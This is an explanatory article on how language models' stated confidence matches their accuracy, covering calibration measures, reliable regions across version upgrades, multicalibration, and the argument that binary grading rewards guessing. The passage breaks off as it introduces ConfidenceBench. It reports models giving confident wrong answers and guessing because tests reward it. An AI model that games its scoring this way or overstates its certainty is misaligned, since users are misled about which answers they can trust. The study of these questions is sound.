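# How well language models' stated confidence matches their accuracy, and what a version upgrade does to their reliable answers

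## Confidence, accuracy and the set of questions a model answers reliably

Language models, the computer programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions in ordinary prose, which they generate one short piece at a time. Their wrong answers often read as fluently as their correct ones, so it is hard to tell them apart by the writing alone. One remedy is to ask the model how sure it is. It will usually reply with a number, such as 80%, and anyone with an answer key can compare these numbers with how often the model is right.

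Weather forecasters faced the same problem long ago. Glenn Brier published a score for probability forecasts in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950, and researchers still use it. A forecaster is *calibrated* if rain falls on 80% of the days to which she gave an 80% chance of rain. For a language model the condition is that, of the answers it gives at 80%, 80% are right, and likewise at every other level. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote this as

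$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

Calibration is a property of a set of answers. One wrong answer given with 80% confidence doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated, because a well-calibrated model gets about one in five such answers wrong.

### Three signals of confidence

Researchers get a confidence figure out of a model in three main ways, and the figures can disagree about the same answer.

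The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask the model for it, and the probability it gives is its *stated confidence*. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, used a prompt asking for a best guess and the probability, from 0 to 1, that the guess is correct. For multiple-choice questions, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, had models assign a probability to every option and rescaled the probabilities when they did not add up to one. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with themselves, describes asking for the probability before the model answers.

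A different signal comes from the machinery that writes the answer. A model works in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer $y$ to a question $x$ gives the probability of the whole string:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{T} p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}).$$

The product of the token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer, so researchers often take its $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a product of 0.36 and a length-corrected score of 0.6. Both scores measure the probability of a particular wording. If a model divides its probability between "Paris" and "the city of Paris", each phrase scores lower than it would alone, though both are correct. Kim and Kang warn that a token score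 is not necessarily the probability that an answer is right, and that it also depends on the text placed before the answer. Token scores are also not always available to outsiders. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) notes that Claude exposes no token probabilities, and that GPT models expose them only with reasoning switched off.

The remaining signal needs no access to the inside of the model. Put the same question to it $K$ times, find the most common answer, and take the share of the replies that agree with it. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, write this *self-consistency* score as

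$$SC = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat a],$$

where $\hat a$ is the most common answer and the bracket counts 1 for each reply that matches it. Seven matching replies out of ten give 0.7. But a model can repeat an error as steadily as a fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, imagine a model that names the same wrong venue for the first concert of the band Oasis in eight tries out of eight. Its agreement is perfect and its accuracy is zero.

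Agreement among a model's repeated answers is a useful standard in its own right. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, want "I am confident" to mean that the model would probably give the same answer again. They call this match between stated confidence and consistency *faithful* uncertainty. A faithful model can still be confidently wrong, so faithfulness and calibration need separate tests.

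Stated confidence is the only one of these signals that reaches the user. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that people see only the text, including any hedging or refusal, and never the token probabilities. The measures below work with any score between 0 and 1, but the example uses stated confidence.

### Ten answers worked by hand

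Measuring calibration requires a confidence $p_i$ for each answer and an outcome $y_i$ that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The table below shows ten invented answers. Its last column is used later.

| Question | Stated confidence | Outcome | Squared difference | Pass probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | right | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.9 | right | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.9 | right | 0.01 | 0.90 |
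| D | 0.9 | wrong | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| E | 0.7 | right | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| F | 0.7 | right | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| G | 0.7 | wrong | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| H | 0.7 | wrong | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| I | 0.3 | right | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| J | 0.3 | wrong | 0.09 | 0.10 |

A *reliability diagram* groups answers into bins of similar confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) traces the diagram to a 1977 paper by Murphy and Winkler. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The ten answers make three points. At 0.9 the accuracy is 0.75 and at 0.7 it is 0.5, so both points fall below the diagonal, which means overconfidence. At 0.3 the accuracy is 0.5, above the diagonal, which means underconfidence. One weakness, which Guo and colleagues mention, is that the diagram does not show how many answers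 each point represents. The point at 0.3 represents two answers, so a single different outcome would move its accuracy to 0 or 1.

The *calibration gap* reduces the picture to one signed number, mean confidence minus accuracy:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i).$$

The ten confidences average 0.70 and six of the ten answers are right, so $G = 0.70 - 0.60 = +0.10$. A positive gap means overconfidence, as in *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Terms vary across the field; Michael and colleagues call $G$ "overconfidence", and Guo and colleagues use "calibration gap" for the difference within one bin.

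Because the gap is an average of signed differences, errors in opposite directions cancel. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) prevents cancellation between bins by taking the size of each bin's difference before averaging:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and acc and conf are its accuracy and mean confidence. With ten bins of equal width, the four answers at 0.9 contribute $0.4 \times 0.15 = 0.06$, the four at 0.7 contribute $0.4 \times 0.20 = 0.08$, and the two at 0.3 contribute $0.2 \times 0.20 = 0.04$. The ECE is 0.18, higher than the overall gap of 0.10, because underconfidence at 0.3 increases the ECE but reduces the overall gap.

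ECE uses absolute values, so it doesn't show the direction of the errors. If the ten outcomes stay the same but the model states 0.6 instead of 0.9, 0.3 instead of 0.7, and 0.7 instead of 0.3, each bin is off by the same amount as before in the opposite direction. ECE is still 0.18, but the calibration gap changes from +0.10 to −0.10. ECE alone therefore can't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident, which call for opposite corrections. This is why Michael and colleagues also report a signed measure.

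ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. Putting all ten answers in one bin lowers it to 0.10, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out again. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten bins of equal width, while Michael and colleagues add an eleventh for answers given with exactly 100% confidence. Small differences in ECE between papers therefore deserve little weight.

The *Brier score* avoids bins altogether. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

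$$BS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

The squared differences in the table add up to 2.58, which gives 0.258. Question D alone, wrong at 90%, accounts for almost a third of it. The attraction of the Brier score is that a model cannot improve it by misreporting. If the real chance of being right is $q$ and the model states $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

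and that is lowest when $p = q$. Statisticians call a score with this property a *proper scoring rule*. The same formula supplies a useful yardstick. Someone who guesses blindly among four options, and says 25% each time, has an expected score of $0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.1875$.

The formula also splits the Brier score into two parts. For the three groups of answers in the table, the $(p-q)^2$ part is 0.033 and the $q(1-q)$ part is 0.225. Setting each group's stated confidence equal to its accuracy would remove the first part but not the second, larger part, which comes from right and wrong answers that share a confidence level.

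### Discrimination is a different property

*Discrimination* is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}})$$

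Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 11 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 5, and the two tie in 8. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is $(11 + 4)/24 = 0.625$, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes another way to calculate the same figure, which gives the measure its name. A user sets a confidence threshold and accepts only answers at or above it. At a threshold of 0.9, she accepts three of the six right answers and one of the four wrong ones. At 0.7, she accepts five of the right answers and three of the wrong ones. Plotting the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted, for every threshold, produces a curve, and the area under it is again 0.625.

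AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving all ten leaves it at 0.625 but changes the calibration gap from +0.10 to −0.25. A model that states 99% on each of the six right answers and 98% on each of the four wrong ones discriminates perfectly but is overconfident by almost 39 points. Conversely, as Yona and colleagues observe, a model that always states 60% and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate at all. A study that reports only one of these properties therefore provides no evidence about the other.

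### The reliable region and the answers a user can pick out

A language model usually chooses its tokens partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next. The *pass probability* of a question, $\pi(q)$, is the chance that the model answers it correctly. Researchers estimate it by asking the question repeatedly and taking the share of correct replies. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked each question ten times. Calderon and colleagues asked each question eight times and left out replies that their grader could mark neither right nor wrong.

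A single try is a poor measure of a model's pass probability, especially when comparing versions. Suppose the old and new versions of a model both have a pass probability of 0.5 on some question. If each is asked once, there is a 25% chance that the old version will be right and the new one wrong, even though the pass probability hasn't changed. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls this change from right to wrong a *negative flip*.

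Now fix a set of questions $Q$ and a target $t$, say 90%. The *reliable region* of a model is the set of questions on which it reaches the target:

$$R_t = \{\,q \in Q : \pi(q) \ge t\,\}.$$

In the table, the region at $t = 0.9$ consists of questions A, B, C, E and I. Models with the same average accuracy can have regions of different sizes. At $t = 0.9$, a model that always answers 80% of the questions correctly and always fails the rest has a region covering 80% of them, while a model with a pass probability of 0.8 on every question has an empty region.

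The closest published measure is Calderon and colleagues' "correct ≥ p", the share of questions that a model answers correctly with an estimated probability of at least $p$. For each question, they use the observed share of correct replies to estimate how likely the model would be to reach $p$ in a new run of the same length, and they count the question if that likelihood exceeds one half. With eight tries and $p$ = 87.5%, a question counts if at least seven replies are correct.

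When each question is tried only a few times, the edge of any such region is uncertain. If a model's true probability of answering a question correctly is 0.9, it will get at least nine out of ten tries right only about 74% of the time. At 0.8, which is too low for the question to belong in the region, it will still do so about 38% of the time. Ten tries per question are enough to estimate roughly how large a region is, but not enough to reliably tell whether a particular borderline question lies inside it.

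A user, in any case, sees none of this. She has one answer and one stated confidence, and no answer key. What she can pick out is the set of answers whose stated confidence $s(q)$ reaches some threshold $c$:

$$S_c = \{\,q \in Q : s(q) \ge c\,\}.$$

At a threshold of 0.9, she accepts A, B, C and D. A, B and C lie in the reliable region, but D does not, since the model would be right there only one time in five despite stating 90% confidence. She also leaves out E and I, which the model almost never gets wrong. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 adds E, but also F, G and H, and half of what she now accepts lies outside the region.

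If stated confidence equalled pass probability on every question, the selected set and the region would coincide for $c = t$. *Position* proposes rewarding something close to this, by scoring the stated number against the model's accuracy over repeated answers to the same question. Ordinary calibration is a weaker condition. If a model states 90% confidence on ten questions, it is calibrated on them if all ten have a pass probability of 0.9, but also if nine have a pass probability of 1 and the tenth has 0. All ten questions are in the region in the first case, but in the second the model fails one of them every time, and its stated confidence doesn't distinguish that question from the other nine. A user also can't safely rely on her own sense of what is hard if the model has a *jagged* accuracy profile, meaning accuracy that varies sharply between kinds of question in ways that human difficulty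 does not predict.

Suppose a new version of the model has a reliable region made up of A, B, E, F, G and H. The region now holds six questions instead of five, so a developer could fairly report an improvement. But the new version no longer answers questions C and I reliably, and someone whose work depended on C is worse off. A comparison of versions therefore needs to count the losses as well as the net change.

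The remaining questions are whether a model's stated confidence reveals its reliable region, and whether an upgrade keeps that region and enlarges it. Yona and colleagues make a similar distinction for factual knowledge, between expanding what a model knows and improving its awareness of where that knowledge ends, and progress on one need not bring progress on the other. In practice, though, the answers to the two questions are related. If stated confidence tracked the region closely, a user could tell from it which questions the region included after each upgrade. Otherwise, she may learn that C has dropped out of the region only after relying on a wrong answer.

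## What the mathematics says about flat confidence, upgrades and guessing

A model with *flat* confidence, such as the one described earlier that always states 60%, can be perfectly calibrated and still not help its user find the questions it answers reliably. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a model answers the same number of questions in geography, grammar, chemistry and law, and gives every answer a confidence of 85%. Suppose also that all questions within a domain are equally hard for it, so its chance of answering each one correctly equals its accuracy in that domain.

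| Domain | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Calibration gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 99% | 85% | −14 |
| Grammar | 97% | 85% | −12 |
| Chemistry | 92% | 85% | −7 |
| Law | 52% | 85% | +33 |
| All questions | 85% | 85% | 0 |

All the answers have the same confidence, so they fall into one bin however the bins are drawn. Confidence and accuracy in that bin are both 85%, so ECE is 0. The four gaps between confidence and accuracy are large, but they cancel, as they would for any four accuracies that average 85%.

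The model is underconfident where it does well and overconfident where it does badly. Psychologists call this the *hard-easy effect*, and here the arithmetic of averages is enough to produce it.

The ECE of 0 also holds only for this mix of questions. If half the questions were about law and the other three domains shared the rest equally, accuracy would be 74% and the model would be overconfident by 11 points. On legal questions alone it would be overconfident by 33 points, so a lawyer who asks only those can't rely on the developer's ECE.

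### The part of the Brier score that calibration misses

The Brier score does register the problem, though it takes some work to see where. A model that says 85% and is right 85% of the time has an expected score of $0.85 \times 0.15 = 0.1275$. Now imagine a *domain-aware* version, which gives exactly the same answers but states 99% in geography, 97% in grammar, 92% in chemistry and 52% in law. Its score is

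$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.01 + 0.97 \times 0.03 + 0.92 \times 0.08 + 0.52 \times 0.48}{4} = 0.09055,$$

or about 0.0906. Both versions have an ECE of 0. The difference between their scores, 0.03695, is the variance of accuracy between the domains:

$$\frac{0.14^2 + 0.12^2 + 0.07^2 + 0.33^2}{4} = 0.03695.$$

Law alone contributes almost three quarters of it.

This is a special case of a result that Murphy published in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Sort the answers by stated confidence into $K$ levels. Let $n_k$ be the number of answers at level $k$, $p_k$ the confidence there, $a_k$ the accuracy there and $\bar a$ the overall accuracy. Then

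$$BS = \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}(p_k-a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}(a_k-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

The *reliability* term is squared calibration error, so lower is better. Murphy's use of the word is unrelated to the reliable region. *Resolution* measures how far accuracy at each confidence level is from overall accuracy. It is subtracted, so more resolution lowers the score. *Uncertainty* depends only on how often the model is right. In the earlier example of ten answers, the 0.225 that recalibration could not remove is the uncertainty, 0.240, minus the resolution, 0.015.

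| Version of the 85% model | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat confidence | 0 | 0 | 0.12750 | 0.12750 |
| Domain-aware confidence | 0 | 0.03695 | 0.12750 | 0.09055 |

So a model with flat confidence loses all its resolution and nothing else. The loss also appears in AUROC, which is 0.5 for the flat version, because every pair of answers ties in confidence, and about 0.86 for the domain-aware version.

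*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows how to calculate the terms without sorting forecasts into levels by hand. The terms are differences between the scores of the issued forecast, a recalibrated forecast, and a forecast that always gives the base rate. In the example, the flat model always gives the base rate, so subtracting 0.09055 from 0.12750 gives the resolution directly. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the decomposition from squared error to proper scoring rules in general.

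Statistical correction can fix reliability but not resolution, as Zhu and Ebert note about weather forecasts. The flat model's confidence has nothing to correct, because the only input would be the stated 85%, which is already right on average. A useful correction would need more information about each question, such as its domain.

*Beyond calibration* (2022) uses the term *grouping loss* for the loss from this hidden variation among answers that share a confidence level, and shows that binning can inflate it. The 0.03695 in the example includes only variation between domains. If half the law questions were about contracts, with 90% accuracy, and half were about tax, with 14%, the average for law would still be 52%, and even the domain-aware version would mislead anyone with a tax question.

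### An upgrade that raises the average and shrinks the region

Now the developer releases a new version, which states 90% confidence on every question. It is far better at law, a little better at chemistry and worse at grammar.

| Domain | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old gap (points) | New gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 99% | 99% | −14 | −9 |
| Grammar | 97% | 85% | −12 | +5 |
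| Chemistry | 92% | 94% | −7 | −4 |
| Law | 52% | 82% | +33 | +8 |
| All questions | 85% | 90% | 0 | 0 |

This is a good release by the usual summary measures. Mean accuracy rises by five points, ECE stays at 0, the Brier score improves from 0.1275 to 0.0900, and the worst domain gap shrinks from 33 points to 9. But the reliable region at a 90% target shrinks from three domains to two, because grammar loses 12 points and drops below the target, while law gains 30 points but still doesn't reach it.

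Stated confidence would make matters worse for a user who accepts only answers with a stated confidence of 90% or above. With the upgrade, the share of questions inside the reliable region falls from three quarters to half, yet she goes from accepting no answers to accepting all of them. On grammar, the model's confidence rose by five points while its accuracy fell by twelve.

The verdict on the upgrade depends on the target, as the next table shows.

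| Target | Old reliable region | New reliable region | Effect of the upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Geography, grammar, chemistry | All four | Gains law |
| 85% | Geography, grammar, chemistry | Geography, grammar, chemistry | None |
| 90% | Geography, grammar, chemistry | Geography, chemistry | Loses grammar |
| 93% | Geography, grammar | Geography, chemistry | Loses grammar, gains chemistry |
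| 95% | Geography, grammar | Geography | Loses grammar |

Someone who checks every answer anyway may be content with 80%, and the new version is better for her in every respect that matters. It is worse for someone who needs 95%. At 93%, the old and new regions are the same size, so a count of reliable questions would show no change, even though the new region excludes half of the old one.

The new region contains the old one at *every* target only if no question's pass probability falls. If the probability falls for some question $q$, from $\pi_{\text{old}}(q)$ to $\pi_{\text{new}}(q)$, then at the target $t = \pi_{\text{old}}(q)$, $q$ lies inside the old region but outside the new one. This can happen even when the average pass probability rises, because gains on other questions can offset the loss.

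The other fact is how little a high average guarantees. Every question outside the region falls short of certainty by more than $1-t$, and the average shortfall over all questions is $1-\bar a$. The share of questions outside the region therefore satisfies

$$\text{share outside } R_t \;\le\; \frac{1-\bar a}{1-t},$$

which is a form of Markov's inequality. With mean accuracy and target both at 90%, the right-hand side is 1, so the average alone excludes almost nothing. At 99% mean accuracy, up to a tenth of the questions could still lie outside. To guarantee from the average alone that no more than 1% do, a version would need a mean accuracy of 99.9%.

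### Calibration within many groups, and its price in data

One response to flat confidence is to require calibration within each group of questions as well as overall. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) developed this idea, which they called *multicalibration*, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* out of concern about discrimination. A lender who gives every member of a poor community that community's average chance of repaying a loan is calibrated over the community, yet she turns away the members who would certainly have repaid. The flat model similarly gives every geography question the same confidence.

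For language models, the individuals are questions and the hidden probability is the pass probability $\pi(q)$. Fix a collection $\mathcal{C}$ of groups, which may overlap. A confidence function $s$ is $\alpha$-multicalibrated if, for every group $S$ in the collection and every confidence value $v$,

$$\bigl|\,v - \text{average of } \pi(q) \text{ over the questions in } S \text{ with } s(q)=v\,\bigr| \le \alpha.$$

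(The formal definition allows the condition to fail for a small share of each group.) With the four domains as groups, the flat model satisfies the condition only for $\alpha \ge 0.33$, because of the law domain, while the domain-aware version satisfies it with $\alpha = 0$.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm for getting there starts from some confidence function, looks for a group and a confidence value where the two averages differ by too much, shifts the confidence of those questions, and repeats. Starting from 85% everywhere, it might find law first and move it to 52%. That step would lower the Brier score by $0.25 \times 0.33^2 \approx 0.027$. Three more corrections would yield the domain-aware version. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the result's mean squared distance from the true probabilities exceeds that of the best starting predictor by less than $6\alpha$, so the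 corrections are guaranteed to do little harm to predictive quality only when $\alpha$ is small. At $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound permits an increase of 0.3, which is more than the flat model's entire Brier score.

The real cost lies in the data, since somebody has to collect questions with known answers from every group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an upper bound on the number of labelled examples that grows as

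$$\frac{\log|\mathcal{C}|}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}},$$

where $\gamma$ is the share of all questions in the smallest group. Adding more groups is cheap, because their number enters only through a logarithm. Small groups are dear. If the smallest group shrinks to a quarter of its size, the bound rises eightfold.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows how the number of examples needed depends on the tolerated error $\varepsilon$, measured as in ECE. Ignoring logarithmic factors, plain calibration takes about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ examples, the same as estimating a single average. Multicalibration takes about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ when the number of groups may grow as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Halving the tolerated error therefore takes about four times as much data for plain calibration and about eight times as much for multicalibration. The proof of the lower bound for multicalibration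 uses groups chosen so that any predictor calibrated on all of them must recover the fine detail of the underlying probabilities, so some practical collections of groups may need fewer examples.

For a fixed list of groups, the number of samples needed goes back to growing as $\varepsilon^{-2}$, because one can sort the questions into cells by which groups they belong to and estimate the accuracy in each cell. The multiplier in front of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ grows with the number of cells. Four separate domains make four cells, but ten overlapping groups can make as many as $2^{10} = 1024$.

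The 2026 paper's error measure also weights each group by its size. Law makes up a quarter of the questions, so the flat model's 33-point gap there counts as $0.25 \times 0.33 = 0.0825$. If law made up 1% of the questions, the same gap would count as 0.0033, and a developer could report a small multicalibration error while lawyers saw no improvement. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' condition avoids this by holding within each group, which is partly why $\gamma$ appears in their bound.

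How much this would help a user find the reliable region depends on the groups, which must be recognisable from the question itself. A user can recognise a law question, for example, but can't tell from a question whether the model will get it wrong. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that protecting every possible subgroup would amount to perfect prediction, which no small sample can support. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) applied the approach to language models' confidence scores, where the choice of groups matters as much as it does in lending.

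Each version needs fresh labelled questions from every group, because an upgrade can change the model's accuracy in each one. If the developer attached the old domain-aware figures to the new version, it would be overconfident by 12 points on grammar and underconfident by 30 on law.

### When a wrong answer costs nothing

The old version answers every law question, although it gets nearly half of them wrong. An adviser with that record would often do better to say "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech suggest that models guess because most tests give them no credit for saying so.

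Under *binary grading*, a right answer scores 1, and both a wrong answer and an abstention score 0. If the model's best guess has probability $q$ of being right, answering earns $q$ on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better whenever $q > 0$. The paper's opening example is a request for Kalai's birthday. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A model that guessed on 365 such questions would get about one right and 364 wrong, and would still outscore a model that abstained each time.

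In the four-domain example, if the old version abstained on law instead of guessing, its wrong answers would fall from 15% of all questions to 3%. Its score under binary grading would also fall, from 0.85 to 0.72, making it look like a much weaker model on a ranking by accuracy.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to take off $L$ points for each error and to state the penalty in the question. An answer with probability $q$ of being right then has an expected score of

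$$q - L(1-q),$$

which is positive exactly when $q > L/(1+L)$. To place the break-even point at a chosen confidence $t$, solve $t = L/(1+L)$ for the penalty:

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

If $t = 0.75$, the penalty for a wrong answer is $L = 0.75/0.25 = 3$. At 80% confidence an answer earns $0.80 - 3 \times 0.20 = +0.20$ on average, at 70% it earns $0.70 - 3 \times 0.30 = -0.20$, and at 75% it earns zero, the same as abstaining. The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty as 2, which would put the break-even point at two thirds. The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), has the correct value of 3. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues also observe there that giving partial credit of $t$ for abstaining, with no penalty for errors, creates the same incentives.

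Human examinations have long used penalties of this kind. The preprint lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE and earlier forms of the American SAT. It adds the proposals that the test should state the threshold and that existing mainstream benchmarks should adopt this scoring. If the threshold is hidden, a model that abstains often and one that rarely abstains each do well under some penalties and badly under others. If the question states the threshold, a single model can do best under every penalty by answering exactly when its chance of being right exceeds that threshold. The preprint calls this *behavioural calibration*. Apart from questions exactly at the threshold, a model that achieved it question by question would answer inside its reliable region $R_t$ and abstain everywhere else, so such a test directly checks whether the model can identify that region.

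The next table gives the average score per question for the two constructed versions, assuming each answers or abstains based on its stated confidence.

| Penalty (threshold) | Old, flat 85% | Old, domain-aware | New, flat 90% | New, domain-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 (50%) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 (75%) | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 9 (90%) | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.325 |

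With low penalties, knowing the domain doesn't improve the score, because answering raises the expected score even in law. At a penalty of 3, the flat old version answers everything because its 85% confidence exceeds the 75% threshold, and its mistakes in law lower its score to 0.40. The domain-aware old version skips law and scores 0.63. The new version is more accurate overall but scores less than that with either kind of confidence. At a penalty of 9, flat confidence gains neither version anything, since the old one abstains on every question and the new one has an expected score of zero whether or not it answers.

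### Tests of the argument, and objections to it

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in their preprint. Nine use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit. This supports the premise about how the field scores models.

The 2026 version adds an experiment on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers tested a simple safeguard in which each model answered a question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained. The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy, GPT-5's from 0.49 to 0.42 and Grok 4's from 0.49 to 0.36, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. But when the same replies were scored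 with a penalty of 1 for each error, the safeguard raised every model's score, GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.21. Together, the two scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of all questions to about 14%.

When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the safeguard performed better at every penalty they tried, including zero. The result at zero deserves less weight because it doesn't test abstaining. Abstaining makes no sense without a penalty, so the researchers replaced the safeguard there with a procedure in which the model picked the better of its two answers. The gain at zero comes from that second attempt.

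Stating a penalty of 1 was enough to improve the unaided models' scores, and it raised Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right, even though the instructions made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%. On these questions, then, the models could not tell which of their answers were reliable, even with an explicit incentive to do so. The study used default settings and did not equalise cost, so it is a poor guide to which of the four is best.

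Kate Soule, who directs technical product management for IBM's Granite models, objected that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything is not useful either, IBM Think reported. The penalty scheme partly addresses this, because constant abstention scores 0 and any model that can find questions above the threshold scores higher. But Soule also doubts that better benchmarks will be enough, and expects models to need separate tools to check their statements against evidence. Santosh Vempala, one of the paper's authors, told the same outlet that softening the penalty on "I don't know" during *pretraining*, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, might harm overall performance. He said nobody fully understands why that stage works so well.

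The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* holds that the argument was already familiar, and that only the claim that changes to training and evaluation could fix the problem was new. The researchers largely concede that the argument was familiar, since they cite earlier work on error penalties. Research on the incentives has continued, for example in *I-CALM* (2026), which concerns rewards for abstaining according to confidence.

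Some critics hold that false answers are inevitable however one grades them. The preprint replies with a counterexample: a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator, which otherwise says "I don't know", never states a falsehood. For a model fresh from pretraining, however, Kalai and colleagues prove something close to the critics' claim:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

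Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and false texts it might plausibly write. The term $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the error rate of a classifier built from the model and tested on a mixture of half valid texts and half random false ones. It classifies a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. A false text that the classifier wrongly accepts illustrates the factor of 2. The text makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the mixture, but the model writes it with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, which is more than twice that share. Birthdays have no pattern that would let a model tell a valid date from a false one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts false answers on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

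The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration in the probabilities that a model gives to strings of words, not in the confidence it states. It compares how often the model gives a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ to training texts and to its own texts. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, and the bound then implies that the model must make errors. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a finished model which avoids falsehoods should be poorly calibrated in this sense. Such a model can still be perfectly calibrated in its stated confidence, so the theorem does not justify accepting overconfident numbers.

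The authors also acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test that states one is less like ordinary use. They add that sorting replies into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores hedged answers and treats a trivial slip the same as a dangerous one.

A larger limitation is that the proof can't establish that benchmark scores made any particular model guess. It shows only which strategy gives a test-taker the highest score. OpenAI's own summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The SimpleQA experiment doesn't settle this either, because it changed the prompts and scoring for models that were already trained. Testing the causal claim would require training otherwise identical models under different grading rules and comparing how often they guess.

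The argument also doesn't explain why stated confidence should be flat. Binary grading ignores the stated number, so a model that guesses on every law question with a stated confidence of 52% gets the same score as one that guesses with a stated confidence of 85%. To reward honest confidence, an evaluation has to score the stated number, for instance with the Brier score. Developers can also build this kind of score into a model's training.

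## Benchmarks that ask models how sure they are

A few benchmarks already score the numerical confidence models state. Because many models answer the same questions, the results give some evidence on whether more capable models are better at recognising their own mistakes.

### ConfidenceBench and the blind guesser

In July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues introduced ConfidenceBench, a set of 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. They tested 15 frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, counting GPT-5 three times because they ran it at three levels of reasoning effort. Each model answered every question three times. The first author wrote the questions by hand, and the researchers keep them private so that they don't end up in training data.

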